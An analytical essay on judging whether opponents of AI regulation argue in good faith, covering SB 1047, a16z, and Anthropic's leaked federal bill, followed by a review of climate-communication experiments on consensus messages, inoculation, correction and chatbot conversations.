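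The accuracy of the objections is more revealing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) separates honest disagreements, such as whether to regulate models or their uses, from false claims about what the bill said. For example, opponents said developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, but the bill at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.

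Another claim was that developers could go to prison for perjury. Y Combinator promoted the idea that merely failing to foresee misuse could lead to this, although perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. On its campaign page, a16z warned start-ups that they could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities. In the letter to Senator Wiener, it conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and argued instead that executives would have to swear to judgements about very uncertain risks. This argument is much better than the more frightening one a16z gave start-ups. The difference only faintly resembles a contradiction between private and public statements, because campaigners of every kind simplify for the public.

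The firm also wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, "regardless of training costs". That was literally defensible, because the limit quoted in the letter was set in computing power, not money. But the letter names only three existing models that had reached that limit, so few start-ups could have come near it. The firm then cited a separate clause on modified copies, which had no limit, to argue that the law would apply to anyone who altered a covered model. Brookings thinks a16z misread the bill's definition of a developer.

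Someone who drops a false claim after a correction probably believed it. Wiener answered a16z's claims on 1 July. A month later, the firm still defended most of them, though with legal arguments that he could answer.

In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accuses a16z of "outright lies" and says that it hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The firm described itself as a responsible member of California's business community and rejected the label "fearmongers". According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California.

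There is strong evidence that opponents spread some false claims, and a16z almost certainly expected the bill to hurt its investments. On Lamb and Mattila's scale, it is "more likely" that a16z knowingly misled the public, but not "highly likely", because no internal document shows what its partners believed. Other opponents, such as Andrew Ng and the members of Congress who opposed the bill, need to be judged separately, even where they made similar claims.

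### The drive to override state laws

In 2025 House Republicans tried to ban states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have stopped the states without putting federal rules in place, so it is a good test of whether people who had said SB 1047 was a matter for Congress meant it. Those who then supported the ban without asking for federal rules contradicted their earlier argument. But a politician who openly says that AI needs very little regulation at any level is not misleading anyone, even if their votes delay action.

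The same test applies to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that spent heavily against Alex Bores. Its backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it says it wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. Support for federal rules that would bind its own donors would be good evidence that it is sincere. If it also opposes every serious federal bill, its call to leave regulation to Congress will look like a way to avoid having any rules.

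In August 2025, after intensive lobbying, Colorado postponed its law against discrimination by AI from February to June 2026 (Oduro, 2025, *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*). Oduro, who works on policy at the research institute Data & Society and supports such laws, writes that business groups have warned about "stifling innovation" for years, against bills as different as a 2021 California bill on automated decisions, SB 1047 and its weaker successor in New York.

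Raising the same objection to strong and weak bills suggests that the details don't matter much to the speaker. But this is only moderate evidence of stalling, because people who sincerely think all such rules harm innovation would do the same. The Colorado law's problems may also have been partly real. Its main champion in the state Senate said it had become impossible to find a version that worked for everyone, although Oduro attributes that largely to the industry's refusal to accept even basic requirements.

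According to Constantin, the executives who backed deregulation and later asked for rules thought Trump's improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed. They changed sides once the lack of rules was costing them money, which suggests their interests had influenced their earlier position. But they had also learned that the government can act unpredictably without a law, which could lead a sincere person to change position too.

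### An academic with no industry ties

A hypothetical professor takes no money from AI companies, thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and opposes licensing. These views are similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. By the earlier numbers, the lack of a financial interest lowers the chance that the professor is stalling from 20% to about 6%.

Three of the six questions would still count against the professor, who may be completely sincere. Ten years of publishing the same doubts means a yes on track record, a book full of objections means a yes on density, and newspaper articles and committee testimony mean a yes on professional setting. The reworded questions give a better picture. If the professor supports audits and incident reports, and can name a result that would be alarming, the professor is very unlikely to be stalling. Another test is how a sceptic responds to events. A sceptic who said that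 AI would never discover new mathematics can now either revise that view or find excuses for keeping it.

Speakers can have a reputation to protect as well as money to gain. A professor who has publicly predicted that AI progress would stall, or that it would lead to disaster, will be embarrassed if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Either kind of professor can also sell more books by being dramatic than by being cautious.

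It is also hard to establish that an AI researcher has no industry ties. Universities lack the computing power to study the largest models, so many academics depend on companies for access. Wei and colleagues found that industry ties are common even among people who study the ethics of AI. A careful check would cover grants, donated computing power, advisory board seats, consulting and shareholdings.

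Companies can also benefit from academics whose opinions they haven't paid for. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". A company can invite such an academic to speak to legislators or join an advisory board. The academic then makes the argument sincerely, while the company spreads it to delay action. How often legislators hear an argument therefore doesn't reliably show how many experts believe it.

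### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic and asks for regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to members of Congress, and many safety advocates were appalled.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the company's bill with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July. Both bills would make AI companies hire outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the easiest and cheapest audits. Both bills would override state laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because it might cause a catastrophe.

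Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the threshold is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

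Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety, but grants that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research.

#### Anthropic's account

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put proposals the company had already published into legal language, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He said that the harm threshold came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but he agreed that the section on state laws needed rewriting. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply and rejects most of it. For example, Cimino had compared the power to halt a model to workplace safety law, and Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with advanced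 AI may be impossible to undo.

Dario Amodei gave his own account in a post on X on 7 December, published in translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He took responsibility and admitted that the draft would have overridden too many state laws. He said he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. By his account, some congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's proposals as a bill, and his staff had written one quickly. He promised to support mandatory testing and audits, waiting periods before AI could speed up its own development further, and federal rules that are mainly a minimum for the states.

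Amodei also defended giving courts a role. He argued that an agency that can block models as it pleases may become lax, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge becomes rigorous. Researchers could check this claim about institutions against other industries. Mowshowitz proposes an option that Amodei leaves out. The government could block a model first and the company could challenge the decision quickly in court, so the agency would still have to justify itself.

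#### Weighing the evidence

Anthropic has a clear financial interest in weak blocking powers, but it also has an honest reason to fear strong ones, because the administration had already put export controls on it. Its record is mixed. Brookings says Anthropic asked for the amendment that greatly weakened SB 1047 by stopping California's attorney general from suing a company until a disaster had happened or was imminent. Amodei says the original bill could never have become law, and that he spent weeks looking for a compromise and called the governor to support the result. He adds that Anthropic then paid to oppose Leading the Future.

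Anthropic has also backed rules that its competitors dislike. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. This support is good evidence of sincerity, though the leaked draft would probably have overridden a state law of this kind.

The most worrying evidence is the gap between Anthropic's public and private positions. Cimino says that since 2024 the company has wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. But the draft it circulated privately would have overridden several of those laws in exchange for a standard that critics considered weak. How much this matters depends on how much more likely such a gap is from a stalling company than from an honest one. If it is twice as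 likely, an initial suspicion of 20% rises to 33%. If it is eight times as likely, the suspicion rises to 67%. The lower ratio seems more reasonable because haste and poor supervision could easily explain a badly drafted section, though they are a poor excuse from a company that considers the danger grave.

It is "more likely" that business interests influenced the draft, and "unlikely", though far from ruled out, that Anthropic deliberately misled people about wanting strong rules. Suspicion of deception would decrease if Anthropic supported a bill that provided for licensed evaluators and left state laws in force. It would increase greatly if a second private draft fell short of the company's public promises.

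### Mistakes in judging intent

The most common mistake is to treat a financial interest as proof of bad faith, which the earlier calculation shows it is not. People also notice the other side's interests more readily than their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because the companies making them would benefit if the rules failed. Supporters of regulation have interests too. Safety organizations raise money from people who are worried about AI, and a law that requires audits creates work for auditors. Nat Purser, a critic of Anthropic's draft, works for AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of AI companies, and a fair judge would ask the same six questions about AVERI as about a16z. Purser argued that a federal law that overrides state laws should at least be able to change as AI does, which is a good point whoever benefits from it.

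A speaker's intent matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. When a16z says that early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, or Amodei says that running an AI company has taught him how rules work in practice, outsiders have to rely partly on trust. But they can check a claim about what a bill contains by reading the bill.

Dismissing a claim because of who makes it can also leave real faults in a law. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded a company with money from a16z, warned that SB 1047's shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. The bill's supporters could have dismissed her warning because of that investment. Legislators had already limited part of the rule to copies under the developer's control, but Brookings found that another part still appeared to cover every model. Legislators fixed that wording before the final vote.

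## Choosing a reply: what climate experiments show

People who want action on AI risk have to answer objections, sincere or not. Climate researchers have tested several kinds of reply on tens of thousands of people. They designed most of these replies to counter climate denial, and the replies usually changed people's beliefs about the climate more than their views on what governments should do.

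Researchers often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, the average person who received the reply scores higher than 69% of those who did not. If d is 0.1, the figure is 54%, and with no effect it is 50%.

### Whether delay arguments change minds

A reply is only worth perfecting if the argument it answers influences people. For *Discourses of climate inaction undermine public support for 1.5 °C lifestyles* (2024), Cherry, Verfuerth and Demski held six two-day online workshops with 46 people in Britain in the winter of 2020–21. The groups included frequent flyers from Manchester, fossil fuel workers from Aberdeen and rural commuters from the South-West of England. They discussed 38 ways of cutting emissions, from vegan diets to a tax on frequent flyers.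 Participants liked many of the ideas in principle, but then gave reasons why they would be unfair or would never happen. One woman opposed limits on her holidays, saying "I work hard for it". Others thought older people could not change, or asked about China.

Cherry and colleagues argue that such reasoning weakens public support. But their study was not an experiment and had no comparison group that never heard the arguments. Participants may have brought up China because politicians had persuaded them, or because they already disliked the proposals and wanted a reason to reject them. Cherry and colleagues accept that many of the arguments were reasonable responses to a hard question. They also say researchers still need to find out how strongly delay arguments from politics and the media affect the public.

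Surveys also leave it unclear whether delay arguments reduce support for climate policy, because people who oppose a policy tend to agree with whatever counts against it. DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,500 Americans on how common delay beliefs are and how they might shape support for policy. In a German survey of 966 people, agreement with nine of the twelve delay arguments accounted for 32% of the differences between people in support for climate policy, but less than 1% of the differences in collective action, such as joining protests.

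In the German study, people who agreed with one of the nine arguments tended to agree with the others, even though "it is too late" and "climate policy is unfair to the poor" have little in common. The researchers had instead expected the answers to fall into Lamb and colleagues' four families. The four questions are still a good way to sort arguments, but the argument someone uses may be a poor guide to what would change their mind. An opponent of AI regulation who gives up the argument about China may move on to the one about start-ups.

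The closest to a direct test is an experiment with 6,816 people in 12 countries, including the United States, India and Nigeria. The researchers collected 20 real tweets from opponents of climate science and policy, half attacking the science and half making delay arguments. About 850 participants read all 20 without any warning, and a similar number read none. Compared with those who read none, the readers rated their feelings about climate action about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale (d = 0.33). They were also less sure that climate change was real (d = 0.19), and did less of a tedious number-checking task that paid for planting trees (d = 0.24).

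This is good evidence that a stream of contrarian messages affects people, at least for a few minutes. It does not show how much of the effect came from the delay tweets, because everyone in the group read both kinds. The researchers also asked about feelings rather than support for particular policies, reasoning that feelings come before opinions about policy.

Another experiment bears on technological optimism. Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet, and critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* gave Americans a balanced account of the technology and found no effect, on average, on their support for decarbonization. Support may have risen among people who had been less supportive.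 But a balanced account is very different from a politician's promise that technology will solve everything. Olaf Corry also commented, in an online discussion of the result, that a small effect from a short piece of information is not surprising.

### Consensus messages

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on something. The theory is that many people underestimate how much scientists agree about climate change. Correcting that estimate should make them more likely to believe that humans are warming the planet, then more worried, and finally more willing to support action. Psychologists call the belief about scientific agreement a "gateway belief".

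Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tried this on 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another also read that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider it a crisis, and a third read an unrelated control message. Compared with the control group, the first group changed as follows:

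| Outcome | Effect size (d) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The effect shrinks at almost every step away from the fact in the message. If half of a population supports a policy, a d of 0.02 means about one more supporter in every 100 people, and the top of the range means about four more. Većkalov and colleagues also calculated that the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support for public action as if it had a positive one, which is weak evidence against an effect.

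The changes were small partly because participants already estimated, on average, that 85% of scientists agreed, which was only 12 points too low. The researchers recruited mostly through social media, and 68% of the sample had a university degree. People who were new to the message changed more. So did people on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists, apparently because their estimates started lower. The message did not backfire with either group.

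Adding the 88% figure raised people's estimates of how many experts see a crisis (d = 0.23), but it did not increase belief in a crisis, worry or support for action beyond the 97% message alone. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% agreement may be too low to persuade, or that people already knew about it. Either way, the result is discouraging for consensus messages about AI. The typical AI researcher thinks extinction is unlikely, so it would be false to report a consensus that AI will be catastrophic. A message could report that 72% of researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but that is less agreement than the 88% that failed to increase belief, worry or support.

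A consensus message is also an answer to denial rather than to arguments for delay. Someone who says "we should not cut emissions until China does" may already agree with the 97% of scientists who say that humans are warming the climate.

### Inoculation

Researchers inoculate people against an argument before they encounter it by warning them that someone may try to mislead them and explaining what is wrong with the argument. The term comes from vaccination, which exposes the body to a weakened virus.

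In 2017 van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change, then showed them the Oregon Petition, a list of more than 31,000 people with science degrees who deny that greenhouse gases are disrupting the climate. The petition cancelled the message's benefit. A short warning about such petitions preserved about a third of the benefit, and a detailed one about two-thirds.

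Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested whether a warning about a misleading technique would work without mentioning the particular claim. In their first experiment, with 714 Americans, people who read a misleading news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space estimated the scientific consensus at 63.5%, compared with 68.9% in a control group. Those who first read how the tobacco industry staged fake debates put it at 70.0%. A plain consensus message before the article raised the estimate much more, to 86.1%.

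The second experiment used the Oregon Petition with 392 Americans. The warning used an old cigarette advertisement, in which 20,679 physicians called Lucky Strikes "less irritating", as an example of presenting people without the relevant expertise as experts. Estimates of the consensus were 54.5% in the control group, 44.5% after the petition alone, and 51.6% after the warning followed by the petition. The petition mainly influenced people who strongly favoured free markets, and the warning removed this difference between them and other participants.

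Neither experiment gives much reason to expect a warning to change policy support. In the first, the average score for policy support was 3.50 after the misleading article alone and 3.53 with the warning. In the second, the scores were 3.44 and 3.67, a difference that could be due to chance. Cook and colleagues conclude that the warning stopped the petition from polarizing opinion on policy, but their figures support this only weakly. The warning narrowed the gap between free-market supporters and others by about the same amount whether or not they then read the petition, so it is not clear that it protected them from the petition's influence.

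#### A harder test

The 12-country experiment also tested six inoculations. Each began with the same warning about politically motivated groups, then took a different approach:

- explaining the scientific consensus
- giving reasons to trust climate scientists
- discussing the costs and benefits of climate action openly
- appealing to moral values
- asking people to think about whether information is accurate
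- describing the good feelings that come from acting

After all 20 tweets, none of the six interventions had protected people's feelings about climate action by as much as d = 0.20, the smallest effect the study was designed to detect. The researchers could not rule out smaller benefits, and the appeal to good feelings showed a hint of one. After the first tweet alone, five of the six groups felt more positive about climate action than readers who had received no intervention, by d = 0.10 to 0.17. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive.

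These results conflict with the 2017 studies less than they seem to. The 2017 participants read one misleading text shortly after a warning about the technique it used, while the later participants got a short, general warning and then 20 tweets on many subjects. A small follow-up to the 2017 research found that the protection held against a single misleading message a week later, and a review of 13 articles found inoculation effective overall, especially when combined with a consensus message. Inoculation may therefore give real but narrow protection. People following the AI dispute will hear dozens of objections from many speakers, so their situation is closer to that of the participants who saw 20 tweets.

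Inoculation may still affect what people choose to read. After Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned people about dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food, those people clicked on fewer unreliable headlines, but their clicks on reliable ones did not increase. Telling the warning as a story does not seem to make it more effective. Zhang and Schmierbach found no difference between stories and plain explanations in how well people resisted climate misinformation.

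The method has a drawback that matters more for AI than for climate. In the first 2017 experiment, people who read about staged debates also trusted contrarian scientists less. That is reasonable when the contrarians are wrong about something the evidence has settled. But AI researchers who doubt the danger may be right, and a warning that industry manufactures doubt would make people trust them less too. A warning that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products could also reduce trust in researchers who are sincerely worried. It is safer to inoculate people against a specific false claim, such as that SB 1047 would have jailed developers for failing to foresee misuse.

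### Correction

People hear a correction after they have heard the claim. Schmid and Betsch (2019) ran six online experiments with 1,773 participants, mostly about vaccination, to find out how to answer a science denier in a public discussion. An advocate for the science could correct the facts, expose the denier's technique, do both, or say nothing. For instance, if the denier demanded a vaccine that is 100% safe, the advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record or point out that no medical product meets that standard.

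Not replying was worst for the audience's attitudes and intention to get vaccinated. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage, and using both was no better than using one. Replies that expose the technique are easier to prepare because the same few techniques appear in many disputes. The demand for certainty, for example, appears on both sides of the AI dispute, where some people want proof of danger before any rule and others want proof of safety before any release.

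But a reply that criticizes the speaker's technique works only if the technique is faulty. Calling the China objection "whataboutism" doesn't answer it, since the objection can be sound. Responders should check the argument's logic first. If they find no fallacy, they can argue only about the facts.

A meta-analysis of studies on correcting misinformation about science found no reliable benefit overall. The results varied widely, and corrections worked less well on polarized topics such as climate change.

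Even when accurate information changes people's views, the effect may not last. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) followed Americans through four rounds of an experiment, and 2,898 took part in the last. Some read news articles about climate science in the first round. Their beliefs became more accurate and their support for government action rose, including among Republicans. Both gains faded over the following rounds. Reading sceptical opinion pieces weakened them further, but reading articles about the parties fighting over climate policy did not.

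The articles were general reporting, not rebuttals of a particular claim, so a targeted correction might last longer. But the experiment suggests that a campaign would have to repeat its message, and that a survey taken right after a reply will overestimate how much of the effect remains a month later.

### Conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot can ask people why they disagree and reply to their actual reasons, whereas a leaflet can only address reasons guessed in advance. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI model reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choosing by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

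Climate scepticism has proved harder to shift than belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2025 experiment by Hornsey and colleagues, climate sceptics who discussed their doubts with a chatbot changed their views modestly, and the change partly faded over the following weeks. This may be because a conspiracy theory often rests on specific claims that a well-informed chatbot can refute, whereas climate scepticism is tied to politics. Current models are far more capable than those in these experiments, so the results may underestimate what a chatbot can do. A more persuasive chatbot could also argue for a false conclusion.

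Personal messages without a conversation seem to do little to increase support for climate action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter from their own future child. Both letters raised concern for future generations more than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. Every group read something about climate change, so the experiment doesn't show how the letters compare with reading nothing.

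### Replies tested side by side

Replies from separate experiments are hard to compare because researchers ask different questions of different people. A tournament avoids this problem by randomly assigning people among many treatments and measuring the same outcomes for everyone.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 treatments proposed by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small and largely limited to people who were not climate sceptics. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Messages that provoked negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%. No treatment increased the effort people put into a tree-planting task, and several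 reduced it.

Writing a letter raised policy support in this tournament, but reading one did not in Powdthavee and colleagues' experiment. This may be because people who write to a child have to work out their own reasons for acting. Sample size could also explain the difference, since a 2.6% change is easy to miss with 1,654 people.

Which strategy wins a tournament depends on the outcome measured. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, point out that some of the treatments that most increased sharing also reduced climate action. They ran their own tournament of 17 strategies with 7,624 American adults and report that some encouraged both sharing and action without backfiring. However, their main measures were what people intended to do or share and how much good they thought it would do, and did not include support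 for a law.

ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* summarizes an experiment with 13,000 Americans in which climate messages changed beliefs but not donations. The most successful messages combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. This is good support for the combination that van der Linden and colleagues tried, though the messages were again answering denial.

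The next table brings the results together. The figures are not all on the same scale, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Reply | Tested against | What it changed | By how much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus message | Denial | Estimate of scientific agreement | d = 0.47 | Days to weeks in earlier studies |
| | | Support for public action | d = 0.02, possibly zero | – |
| Warning before one misleading text | Denial | Estimate of scientific agreement | 6.5 to 7 points higher than without it | A week in a small study |
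| Warning before 20 tweets | Denial and delay | Feelings about climate action | Less than d = 0.20, possibly zero | Perhaps only the first tweet |
| Asking people to think about accuracy | Denial and delay | Telling true claims from false | d = 0.17 | Measured the same day |
| Answering a denier in a discussion | Denial, mostly of vaccines | Attitudes and intentions | Reduced the damage | Measured the same day |
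| Science news | Denial | Beliefs and support for government action | Rose at first | Faded over later rounds |
| Conversation with a chatbot | Climate scepticism | Sceptical beliefs | Modest | Partly faded within weeks |
| Writing to a future generation | No particular argument | Policy support | 2.6% | Measured the same day |
| Video explaining how policies work | Doubts about policies | Policy support | Rose | Measured the same day |

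### Answering delay arguments

Only three rows of the table involve arguments about policy, and in two of those the researchers mixed delay with denial. One reason there are so few is that a reply to a false statement is easier to test than a reply to an argument about fairness. Lamb and Mattila point out that people can also mislead by leaving things out, without saying anything false. A fact-check can correct little in that case.

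Some disagreements are about values rather than facts. Two people can agree on what a carbon tax would cost a poor family and still disagree about whether the benefit to future generations justifies it. Similarly, they can agree on the risk from AI and disagree about whether to accept slightly more of it in return for earlier cures. Information can help such people see what they are choosing between, but a reply hasn't failed just because they choose differently from the person replying. Cherry and colleagues recommend public deliberation rather than information. They doubt that information will work on delay arguments, because people hold these arguments partly for emotional reasons.

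That seems too pessimistic, because many delay arguments include factual claims about a policy. Economists surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for climate policies depended heavily on three beliefs: whether the policy would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether it would hurt the respondent's own. They showed some people a video about how the policies work and others a video about the effects of climate change. The video about policies raised support, but the video about effects alone did not.

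This is the most useful result for answering people who accept that AI is dangerous but oppose a particular rule. Someone who thinks safety audits would ruin start-ups needs to know which companies would have to pay for them, and someone who thinks incident reports would achieve nothing needs to know what a regulator would do with them. Neither needs another account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. An honest explanation of the rule could also reduce support for it, if the rule turns out to be expensive or easy to evade.

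Being open about costs does not always work. One of the six inoculations in the 12-country experiment set out the pros and cons of climate action. It had no detectable effect on people's feelings after the 20 tweets, and it was the only one with no clear benefit even after the first tweet, although it seems well suited to preparing people for delay arguments. However, the text was short and general, while the economists' videos explained particular policies.

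Asking people to think about accuracy had a more encouraging result. Participants judged 20 further statements, some true and some false, some for climate action and some against. Those who had read the accuracy message were slightly better at spotting false statements that would delay action (d = 0.11), and no more likely to reject true ones. A reply to objections about AI should do the same, since some of those objections are correct. Researchers should therefore include true objections in any test. If all the objections were false, a message that made people reject every objection would look like a success.

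None of these experiments tested a reply to the free-rider argument by itself. One could tell people about the rules China already has, explain how inspectors could check an agreement, or propose a measure that is worth having even if China does nothing. The first two answer different versions of the objection, and the third avoids it. Climate research gives no reason to prefer one over another, except that explaining how a policy works has done better than repeating warnings about the danger.

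If an objection is correct, changing the policy may answer critics better than any message could, as it did when legislators fixed the wording of SB 1047's shutdown rule.

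## What moved climate opinion and policy outside the laboratory

The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening was 71% in late 2008, when Yale and George Mason University began their series of surveys, and 57% in early 2010. By 2020 it was 73%, according to Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*. It was 72% in November 2025, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, and 68% in April 2026, according to Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues' *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). The rise since 2010 looks large mainly because it starts from a low point. The latest drop may not mean much, since each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points.

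Worry has grown more clearly. In March 2026, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, up from 25% in 2011, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* But Democrats and independents account for the increase:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal, average for 2009–2016 | 49% | 29% | 15% |
| Worry a great deal, average since 2017 | 69% | 45% | 11% |
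| Think people are the main cause, 2001 | 72% | 59% | 52% |
| Think people are the main cause, 2026 | 90% | 65% | 28% |

In Gallup's 2001 poll, most Republicans agreed with most Democrats about the cause of warming. The gap between the parties has since grown from 20 points to 62. Gallup interviews different people each year, so these figures can't show how many Republicans changed their minds and how many people who accept the science left the party.

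The parties are also far apart on policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action. The gap has never been below 51 points in the ten years Pew has asked this question. These figures show little sign that years of climate communication persuaded many sceptics.

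Trends like these are weak evidence about causes because so much changes at once. For instance, Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points after each of three unusually warm winters, in 2012, 2016 and 2017. But Donald Trump was running for president during the second and took office during the third.

### What party leaders say

Researchers combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2013 into a quarterly index of public concern about climate change. Concern rose and fell with party cues (signals from politicians about which side of an issue their supporters should take), campaigning by advocacy groups, the weather and the economy. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed the politicians and the economy. Giving the public more scientific information had no detectable effect. The researchers warned that about 50 quarters of data were too few to draw firm conclusions about so many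 possible causes.

An earlier study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found that statements by Democrats in Congress and Republican votes were two especially strong influences on public concern. The Democratic statements were associated with more concern and the Republican votes with less, according to The Journalist's Resource. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) studied climate scepticism using nearly 200 polls and an automated analysis of news coverage. They argue that Republicans became more sceptical largely in reaction to Democratic leaders. Their experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans supports the claim that cues cause some of the change.

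These two findings are compatible. A Democratic leader's speech can worry Democrats and independents enough to raise the national average for concern while making Republicans more doubtful. That would also produce the pattern in Gallup's figures.

General distrust of science among religious or conservative people does not explain the partisan split over climate change well. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but not about evolution, which politicians discuss much less. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people divided by party only as they learned about the issue and where party leaders stood on it. Informing people can therefore push them further apart once the parties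 have taken sides.

AI would follow the same course only if the leaders of the two parties took clear and opposite positions, and so far they have not. Trump has dismissed the warnings and some Democrats have demanded urgent action, but Vance has not ruled out regulation, and senators of both parties voted against the ban on state AI rules. If a clear split does develop, a Republican sponsor would help an AI bill more than another speech by a Democrat about extinction, which could reduce Republican support for the bill.

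### A month of advertisements in two districts

In the summer of 2019, Goldberg, Gustafson, Rosenthal and Leiserowitz tested whether Republicans would listen to people they had more in common with. They showed online videos in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and an evangelical climate scientist. The general explained that rising seas were affecting at least 19 American bases. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reports that the campaign targeted conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it.

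The researchers randomly chose which postal areas got the videos, and people in those areas received about seven on average. Afterwards, the team surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from areas without the campaign. The Journalist's Resource gives these results for the 540 Republicans:

| Belief | Without the videos | With the videos | Difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 7 points | −1 to 15 |
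| People cause it | 19% | 29% | 10 points | 3 to 17 |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | 16 points | 8 to 24 |

The ranges in the last column are rough and assume that half of the Republicans lived in each kind of area. They should be somewhat wider, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Even so, random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than any opinion trend, and the second and third differences are probably not due to chance.

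The effect is surprisingly large. A rise from 25% to 41% corresponds to a d of about 0.45, while the consensus message in the 27-country experiment changed belief in human-caused warming by a d of only 0.10. Advertisements have to compete with everything else on Facebook, so they would normally do worse than a message people read in a survey. The general and the congressman may explain the larger effect, but the trial would need to be repeated before anyone could be confident of that. The researchers did not measure how long the change lasted, and they acknowledge that new beliefs do not always lead to support for policy.

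A similar campaign about AI would need speakers whom sceptics trust and facts as well established as rising seas. A retired general could truthfully tell viewers that AI models broke into real companies during tests, but not that experts agree a catastrophe is coming. The campaign might also have to compete with super PACs with tens of millions of dollars to spend opposing it.

### Scotland's climate assembly

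Lamb and colleagues recommend public deliberation as an answer to delay arguments. One form is the citizens' assembly, in which organizers recruit ordinary people to study a question, hear from experts and agree on recommendations. Scotland recruited about 105 people for an assembly on climate change and paid each member £200 per weekend attended. The assembly began meeting in November 2020 and had produced 16 goals and 81 recommendations by June 2021.

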